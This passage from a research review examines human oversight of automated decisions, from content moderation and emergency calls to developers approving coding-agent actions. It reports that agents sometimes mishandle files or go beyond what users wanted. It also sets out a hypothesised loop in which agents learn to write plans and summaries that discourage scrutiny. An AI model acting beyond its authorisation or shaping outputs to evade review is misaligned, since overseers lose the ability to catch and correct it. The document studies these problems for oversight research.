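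*HateBuffer* (2025) tested software that disguised parts of hateful comments to protect moderators. Two of the four groups took longer to decide, but average accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in all four. The groups saw the comments in different forms, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of extra time.

*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs during their working day. The moderators rated how interesting some news headlines were, and later judged whether those headlines and new ones were accurate. They rated 48.5% of the headlines they had seen before as true, compared with 45.3% of new ones, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines. Moderation work may therefore make people slightly more inclined to believe the false claims they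 see repeatedly. However, the experiment measured belief, and moderators who believe a false claim might still apply a rule to it correctly.

### Reversals and published error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but not of their human moderators. Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" should mean two figures: the share of removals that were correct and the share of violations that the system caught. Otherwise, a platform can choose whichever measure looks best.

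The Act also lets users take disputes to independent bodies, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its staff are closer to expert evaluators than to moderators, and it takes 65 days on average to issue a decision. Most of its decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 went to the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. In the 2,907 cases staff could review, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). They disagreed with 52% of the removals and 63% of the decisions to leave content up.

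A reversal rate can differ greatly from the error rate because users choose which decisions to dispute. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. If users dispute 500 of the 10,000 wrong decisions and 350 of the 990,000 right ones, an appeals body that judges perfectly will overturn 59% of the disputed decisions. The figures from Appeals Centre Europe also don't separate decisions by moderators from decisions by software.

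Meta publishes something closer to an error rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta adds that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That figure is much lower mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of content. The report combines human and automated decisions and doesn't include the share of violations Meta caught.

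Tonneau and colleagues had trained annotators label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. The annotators judged 0.29% of them hateful under Twitter's policy. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to have disappeared than other hateful tweets. Users may have deleted some of the missing 20% themselves, so Twitter probably removed fewer.

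Many of the hateful tweets may never have reached a moderator, so moderators did not necessarily miss 80% of the hate speech they saw. The researchers found that software could not reliably separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, but the 3.2% of tweets it scored highest included about half of the hateful ones. In a simulation where people reviewed the highest-ranked tweets first, the reported number of moderators prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. By these estimates, hiring more moderators would prevent a good deal of harm even if they were no more accurate.

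### What AI leaves for people

By 2026, platforms were giving more of the easy decisions to AI. In December 2025, Meta said it would move to more advanced models over the next few years, so that people would review fewer of the cases that are easy to automate and focus more on the most sensitive and difficult ones. It had begun deploying these systems by March 2026. Neither announcement included the number of human reviewers or a measure of how much harder their cases had become.

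Evidence of job losses is similarly incomplete. Blackwell reports that Twitter lost nearly a third of its trust and safety team after Musk's takeover, but such teams include engineers and policy staff as well as moderators. Tonneau and colleagues say more generally that platforms are cutting costs by replacing human review with automation.

In theory, using AI should give the remaining moderators more time for each case. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) says that this doesn't always happen, and UNI Global Union argues that AI leaves people with more complex cases and a heavier mental load. In an invented example, a shift of 1,500 posts contains 1,350 easy ones that take 10 seconds each and 150 hard ones that take a minute each, so the average is 15 seconds. If AI takes over 1,000 of the easy posts, the average for the rest rises to 25 seconds. If the employer then fills the shift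 back up to 1,500 posts with the new mix, the work takes more than ten hours.

Filtering out harmless posts also raises the base rate of violations. If software removed 90% of the harmless posts from the invented queue with 2% violations and kept every violation, about 17% of the remaining posts would break the rules. Approving everything would then score only 83%, so the accuracy target would be much harder to meet without actually checking the posts. The low-prevalence effect should also weaken. But the moderator's audit would miss any violation the filter wrongly discarded.

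Some moderators may end up checking the machine's decisions instead of making their own. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* proposes that a language model and a person rate the same post, so that the model can check the person's work. This works best if neither sees the other's answer first. A moderator who only confirms the model's label is in much the same position as the one in India who deleted the yellow words. The model's errors may also be harder to find, since in one of Meta's tests the newest language models detected celebrity impersonations better than the company's existing automation and human reviewers.

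## Call handlers working with AI advice

A moderator can leave a difficult post for a colleague, but a call handler has someone waiting for an answer. The handler has to judge a machine's suggestion while listening, asking questions and typing. Researchers have studied this on an emergency line, on a child-welfare hotline and in customer service. The customer-service studies cover text chats, where one person often serves several customers at once.

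### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A dispatcher can tell a caller how to start chest compressions only after recognising that someone's heart has stopped. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen as people spoke. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. If the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in emergency calls.

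Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software flagged 5,242 eligible calls, and the researchers randomly chose whether the dispatcher would see each alert. They then used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to confirm which patients had had an arrest. After they removed false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, 654 calls remained.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). They took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest either way, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds earlier.

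Across the 169,049 calls it analysed, the software flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But it flagged 2.6% of the calls that did not involve an arrest, compared with 0.4% for dispatchers. Because only 0.7% of calls involved an arrest, more than 80% of the alerts were false, and a dispatcher who ignored one was usually right. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that following every alert would have caught another 54 arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest, and a 2.7% increase in such dispatches.

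The researchers think the dispatchers lacked confidence in the alerts, and say they should have provided more training. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the tool also gave no reasons for its predictions. A dispatcher therefore had no quick way to tell a good alert from a bad one during a call. The number of alerts is a less likely explanation, since only about five a day appeared across the whole centre.

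The design of the trial may also have hidden a benefit, because the same dispatchers took calls with and without alerts and may have learned from the alerts to recognise more arrests unaided. The researchers had also planned the trial around a difference of 10 percentage points, the gap between software and dispatchers in an earlier study. But the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without alerts, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points.

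A rough 95% confidence interval from the published counts runs from 2 percentage points worse to 7 better, so the trial can't rule out an improvement that would matter to patients. Dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert, which shows that an alert doesn't guarantee recognition.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used public records about the family to rate each report's risk from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the software flagged the report, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

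Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault had replaced items in a family's history with zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they rejected mistaken flags more often than correct ones.

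The call handlers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that should have had a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw.

These workers did use the software, although ignoring it would have produced a similar pattern. After the county introduced the scores, they investigated 71% of the reports that qualified for a flag, up from 58%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

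De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons why the workers resisted the wrong scores:

- They had heard the call, which the software had not used.
- They could look up the original records, which still showed the history missing from the score, and had time to do so.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the scores existed.
- They were free to disagree, although rejecting a flag took a supervisor's approval.

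The score came without an explanation here as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have exposed the fault, but it could also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong. Someone who forms their own view from the call and the records will disagree with a faulty score more often than with a sound one, even without suspecting a fault. This still protects families, but it depends on the worker having good information besides the score. If the records had been wrong, or the caller had said very little, the worker would have had less to judge by.

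The "correct" score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker made the right decision about a child. Investigation outcomes give some evidence that workers decided well. When they investigated a report whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the agency opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for other reports with those scores. Nobody knows how many children in the reports they turned away also needed help.

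The hotline and the emergency line differ too much to compare their staff directly. But the hotline workers had a second source to check, while the dispatchers had only the conversation that the software was already analysing.

### Suggested replies in customer service

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American company that sells business software. The company gave some of them a tool based on GPT-3, an early language model, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

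Agents using the AI tool solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. New agents also learned faster. After two months with the tool, they performed as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

For the most skilled agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted these agents, or that they accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written something better. These agents still increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else.

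Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. This figure doesn't measure how well they caught errors, because nobody judged which suggestions were wrong. An agent might have rejected a suggested reply because it was false or because they preferred their own wording.

In an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI in Action*) randomly gave about half of 5,940 fairly new customer service agents a tool that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents used its suggestions in 21.5% of chats, and in about four fifths of those chats they sent the suggestions unchanged.

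At the end of each chat, the agent recorded the type of problem. The researchers checked whether the AI's diagnosis matched this record.

| Agents, by earlier customer ratings | Used the suggestion when it matched the record | Used it when it did not match | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% | 7.7 seconds |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% | 6.4 seconds |

If every mismatch between the AI's diagnosis and the agent's record was an AI error, agents were hardly more likely to reject a wrong suggestion than a right one. The highest-rated agents were somewhat more selective in relative terms, using suggestions about a fifth less when the diagnosis did not match. But mismatches are an imperfect measure of AI error. An agent who believed a wrong diagnosis may have copied it into the record, which would count as a match, and a suggestion in the wrong category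 could still have contained a usable reply.

As at the American company, the best agents did worse with the tool. Access to it raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28. Customers of the highest-rated agents also came back with the same problem slightly more often. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how these agents worked. Those who used it spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation, though the evidence for the extra time in other chats is weak (*p* < 0.1). If the explanation is right, AI assistance can lower the quality of service even when its suggestions are good.

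### Supervising AI agents between other chats

By August 2024 Alibaba was testing AI agents that could handle a whole chat themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 647 workers, 302 of whom supervised the AI agents while still serving other customers. Workers in the study had about three chats open at once on average. Because they had limited capacity to monitor the AI, the company also used software to follow its chats and alert the worker when one seemed likely to fail. Workers could take over a chat without waiting for an alert.

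The researchers compared the AI's 11,069 chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Customer rating, out of 5 | Customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
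| Worker took over without an alert | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

Workers started about one takeover in five, and the software prompted the rest. The software may often have raised an alert before workers had a chance to act, so they did not necessarily miss four failures out of five.

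Wang and colleagues conclude that workers should take over chats early. The alerts about frustrated customers tended to come late in a chat, and when workers took over in response, they replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. The researchers suspect that workers saw little hope of saving the conversation.

That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates how badly these takeovers went. A chat entered this group because the customer had become frustrated, whereas the customer in the similar chat handled by a person might have been content. The researchers matched chats by customer, worker and problem characteristics, which can't fully account for anger that builds up during a conversation, so even an excellent takeover might have received a low rating.

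Pay may also have discouraged workers from stepping in. A supervised chat counted the same towards their pay whether they took it over or left it to the AI, so taking over took extra time but earned nothing more. Like a moderator's quota, this pay scheme rewards people for getting through more items.

The chats that nobody took over are the most worrying for a supervisor, because many customers had a poor experience and no one intervened. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the AI communicated.

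Supervising AI chats did not harm the workers' other chats. Customers rated those chats slightly higher than before, by 0.09 points, and workers switched away from them less often. But the AI agents could take fewer than one chat in ten at the time. If workers had supervised several AI chats at once, they might have had less attention for their other chats.

### Busy hours and long shifts

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies how many calls or chats people handle and counts how many wrong AI suggestions they catch. In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, agents used fewer suggestions when they had more chats open. They may have been too busy to read them, or the problems may have differed at busy times. Usage alone doesn't show which suggestions agents rejected, so we can't tell whether they let more errors through. Field evidence on queue length is also hard to find.

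Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied how long nurses had been on shift at a Swedish telephone advice service, where they rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. In the early afternoon, calls went more or less at random to nurses near the end of a morning shift and colleagues who had just started. The morning group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and the afternoon group for 0.6 hours.

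The researchers fixed their predictions and methods before seeing the data. They expected tired nurses to choose higher urgency ratings, which are safer, and to give their usual rating for each kind of complaint more often. Neither happened to any meaningful extent. The odds of a nurse choosing their usual rating were 7% higher in the morning group, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher.

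Nurses at the same service gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning and 21.1% at about midnight. Because people who ring at midnight may be more seriously ill, and other clinics are closed then, a simpler analysis could easily have overstated the effect of fatigue.

An earlier study, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan and colleagues, 2019), did find an effect of going without a break. It covered about 4,000 calls taken by 150 nurses at a Scottish helpline, and measured how often they arranged for a caller to see another health professional the same day, the most cautious option. The odds of this decision rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break. A nurse who made it for half of callers straight after a break would make it for about 57% five calls later.

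The Swedish researchers also compared calls before and after breaks, and their estimates pointed slightly in the opposite direction. Their test was no larger than the Scottish one, at about 3,800 calls for the urgency ratings, and they had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, some of which may have been paperwork. But they fixed the analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. The two studies agree on time into the shift, because Allan and colleagues found no significant link between nurses' decisions and their total workload since the shift began.

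These results are reassuring about an ordinary shift, but neither study measured mistakes. A tired nurse could underrate some callers and overrate others without changing the average rating. A more cautious nurse might catch more serious illnesses while sending more healthy people to a doctor. The Swedish nurses also averaged nearly five minutes between calls, including time for notes, and handled about 21 calls in a six-to-eight-hour shift. The findings can't be extended to someone who watches several AI chats while typing in another.

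### How supervisors check calls

Supervisors can review only a few conversations themselves. At the American company, managers met each agent once a week and gave feedback on a small fraction of the agent's chats. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, managers were often short of time and pointed to a poor figure, such as a long handling time, without explaining how to improve it.

As in content moderation, small random samples usually miss rare errors. The Copenhagen dispatchers failed to recognise about 250 cardiac arrests in 169,049 calls, or one in every 680 calls. About 86% of random samples of 100 calls would contain none of these. Blomberg and colleagues could count them because the national registry recorded who had had an arrest. An emergency service with access to such a registry can look up every missed arrest and review those calls first.

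Customer service rarely has a record of the right answer. Alibaba uses repeat contact as a sign that a chat didn't solve the customer's problem. In the experiment with AI agents, customers came back about the same issue within seven days of 43% of chats. Many of these repeat contacts may have had nothing to do with the workers' judgement, because company rules limit what they can offer. Customer ratings are less complete, since customers rated only 17% of chats.

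Automatic scoring can cover every conversation, as Alibaba's monitoring software does for its AI agents. The software raises an alert when a request is beyond the AI's ability or a customer shows frustration or doubt, so a customer who politely accepts a wrong answer would probably not trigger one. Supervisors would have to sample the chats without alerts to find such errors, as with posts that never reach a moderator.

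## Developers approving the actions of coding agents

Software developers often supervise AI agents as the Alibaba workers did, in between other tasks. A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and checks the results over many steps, and its mistakes can delete files or break a live service. The user is often a skilled programmer who could recognise a bad command. But people delegate work to an agent partly so they can do something else. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says he usually has three or four sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, running at once and checks in when he needs to.

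### How a permission prompt works

A permission prompt appears when an agent proposes an action that its settings don't let it take alone, such as running a command or changing a file. The prompt shows the action, and the agent waits for the user to allow or refuse it. If the user refuses, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that this can feel like overreach to a user who objected to the purpose of the action, not just the particular command.

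According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some agent products ask users to approve a whole plan at once instead of each step, and some let users edit an action before approving it. Users can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance.

Checking an agent's actions is separate from checking its code, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. That type may have been fairly harmless, so the figure doesn't show that most were reckless. However, developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions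 this way more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger evidently wasn't enough to make people careful, though heavy users may simply hear about more incidents.

In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Not every action needs approval, but developers can still face many approval requests.

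Approval prompts can also be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even an expert would have to open the script to know what they were approving.

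### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

Even a careful user would approve nearly every action if nearly every action were safe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API were irreversible. A user who refused exactly those actions would approve 99.2%.

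In a hypothetical example, 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands. One user refuses all five, along with 25 others that seem unnecessary. Another refuses 30 prompts at random and catches 0.15 dangerous commands on average. Both users approve 97% of the prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which Anthropic contrasts with a 3% rejection rate for single actions. People may well look harder at plans, but they might also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. Once they have agreed on a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable.

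The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts. About 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

### A dangerous command in a paid test

Measuring attention requires planting an error. For a coding study, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic built to replace most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

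Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the alert fatigue seen in medicine, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about five commands in six even early in a session.

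The testers also added little to the automatic check. They refused six of the 116 commands it missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the check missed were also harder for the testers to spot, just as the pathologists' errors overlapped with those of their software.

A developer at work might do better than these testers, who had no project of their own to protect. Someone who sees the name of their company's customer database in a command has more reason to stop and read it. Still, it is discouraging that so many testers approved a clearly dangerous command even though they knew they were being evaluated.

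Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but notes that the check would still have let through 11% of the commands. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. The company said then that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

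### What changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong.

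This is plausible, but the number of interruptions is weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to provide technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting a slow agent isn't the same as catching a dangerous command. Users also have to be watching at the right moment to step in, and an irreversible command may finish before anyone can stop it.

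The comparison doesn't follow the same people from their first session to their 750th. Those who kept using the tool may have been more comfortable with delegation from the beginning.

### Shortcuts among experienced developers

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 16 used agents several times a week at work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

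The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent started, planning the work with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched, and the researchers suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly and were fairly easy to check afterwards.

When they reviewed the result, they used several shortcuts:

- **Trusting the plan.** Some assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, so they checked the plan instead of going through the work.
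- **Treating passed tests as proof.** One developer told the agent to run the tests and show the results, because those were easier to review than the code.
- **Skimming.** Developers glanced over the names of functions, the agent's explanations or its summary of the changes.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

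Relying on tests is sensible if the tests are good, as several of the developers said. But an agent that writes both the program and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Human-written tests can miss errors too, as many wrong programs passed the simple tests that Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrote.

Trusting the plan is riskier on a long task, where an agent has more chances to drift from it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, and the failure usually became visible only after a further 67% of the run. Most of these errors were wrong decisions or invented facts about the task. A person approving one command at a time could therefore find every command reasonable even after the run had gone wrong.

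In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Someone who read the whole log could have noticed it, but a user who skimmed a summary might not have. Most of the runs involved answering questions rather than writing software, so the proportion may differ for coding agents.

Not all 17 developers relied on shortcuts. One said they read and approved every line of serious software, and others relaxed their checks mainly for prototypes, where errors do little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't count errors, so the interviews can't show how many the developers missed.

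### A model of a reviewer who tires

If people pay less attention with every prompt, asking them about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer stops a risky action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*)).

Here the load is the number of actions reviewed so far, and *C* is the number the developer can review before tiring. With *C* = 25, the developer's reliability is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then falls to 0.5 at the 50th and reaches its minimum of 0.2 at the 65th.

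In the simulation, software scores 125 actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. A risky action gets through if the software allows it or the tired reviewer approves it. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions to send to the reviewer so that the fewest risky ones get through.

| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Best share to send to the person | Risky actions let through at that share | Risky actions let through if the person reviews everything |
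|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action catches fewer risky ones because harmless actions tire the reviewer before some of the risky ones arrive. If every action were risky, sending the reviewer more would always catch more, since even the most tired reviewer stops one in five. The benefit of sending fewer therefore depends on how well software can identify the harmless ones.

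Turan says the result follows from an assumed decline in reliability, and the simulation measured no people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, so a break would make no difference. Two thirds of the test actions were risky by Turan's labels, a far higher share than a developer is likely to see. Those labels are debatable, because when Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

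The least realistic assumption is probably that reviewers are perfect when fresh. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, and they got worse as the sessions went on. Choosing which actions to send to reviewers like them might help somewhat, but it would not make them reliable.

### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the decline goes beyond a single session: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They apply Bainbridge's argument about automation to agents, and expect users who have lost skill and awareness to approve more readily. If the agent's developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

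There is little direct evidence about agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews with 17 developers, a workshop paper on how closely software engineers engage with coding agents, and personal accounts from users. The interviews show that developers find code they didn't write harder to understand. But developers could have this difficulty on their first day with an agent, and interviewing each person once can't show whether their judgement has declined.

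Evidence of lost skill comes mainly from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite the colonoscopy study from Poland, another that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and older research on automation. This research makes the concern reasonable, but none of it involved supervising an agent. The programming experiments by Shen and Tamkin are more relevant, though they tested learners, not whether experienced developers lose skills they already have.

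Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and people have to follow its plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The usage data doesn't show whether people adapt, because more frequent interruptions could mean that experienced users have learned when to step in, or that they notice problems only after the agent has gone wrong. A better test would be to plant errors in the same developers' work before and after several months of using agents.

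The training loop is possible in principle, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests. But Mitchell and colleagues present the loop with agents as a potential danger, not something they observed. It would occur only if a company trained its agents on approvals or on measures that depend on them. Anthropic collects session data for training from users who agree to this, but that doesn't show it rewards an agent whenever a user clicks "allow".

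Raw approvals would also be a poor training signal. If users accept 97% of actions, an approval hardly distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Rejected plans contain more information and might affect an agent's behaviour more, for example by teaching it to write plans that people are less likely to question.

### More code than people can review

After an agent finishes, its user often submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. Those colleagues now have much more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

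After ten months, the company had nearly reached its target and labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling roughly twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, more pull requests received an automated review than a human one. People also increasingly approved changes without comment. Like a high approval rate, this doesn't prove that they were careless, because the code may have been sound or the automated reviewer may already have commented on its faults.

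The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. That is reassuring, although these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. Because the number of changes doubled, the number of reversals also roughly doubled. The company did not limit its developers' use of AI tools, so the increase in volume may be smaller elsewhere.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated pull requests in public GitHub projects receive no review, and that when they do, the reviewers are mostly AI agents. Many public projects have few people available to review changes, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because human-written changes in the same projects were more likely to be reviewed by people alone.

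Automated review doesn't appear to have removed the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code, judging by a survey of 2,590 people in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code and 93% had seen a review bot comment on a change they were reviewing. The direction of cause is uncertain, since interviews suggested that teams may turn to automated review because they already have too much to read. Automated comments can also need checking, and one interviewee sometimes went back to the code a comment referred to in order to verify it.

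## What improves review when time is short

Automated code comments and AI drafts of doctors' replies save time only if reviewers can check them quickly, which is easier when they point to the evidence. An organisation can also send reviewers fewer items, plant errors to keep them alert, or limit how much they review in a day.

### Help that points to the evidence

When someone who has been sued doesn't respond, an American court can issue a default judgment, which usually gives the plaintiff what they asked for. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in 6% of debt cases, so court staff are mostly the ones who must notice faults in the claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that staff receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases a year. Staff have about four minutes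 to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements, and files in the researchers' sample averaged about 55 pages.

To find out what gets through, the researchers trained law students to check 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Each student took 14.1 minutes per case on average, and the majority view of three students settled each requirement. They found that:

- 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over
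- in 10%, the court should have reduced the amount
- 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first.

About half the sample came from all requests for judgment, including any the court had refused. The court had refused none of the requests in this half on the grounds the audit covered, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment.

The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the model picks out quotations and tables from the file, and software confirms that they appear there. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the highlighted passages. A reviewer can confirm the date of the last payment by opening one page instead of searching all 55.

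In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant after 80 minutes of training. Those with the assistant made roughly half as many errors, getting about 94% of requirements right instead of 88%, a relative gain in accuracy of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster, averaging about 4.3 minutes per case instead of 5.8. Both averages were well under the ten-minute limit.

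The assistant helped most when the answer was hard to find in the file. Errors about how much was owed when the lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%. Errors in comparing the request for judgment with the original complaint, which didn't require a long search, fell by only 5%.

| What the defect should have led to | Reviews of defective cases | Catch rate, without → with assistant | False alarm rate, without → with assistant |
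|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of judgment | 11 | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% |
| Correction by the plaintiff | 44 | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% |

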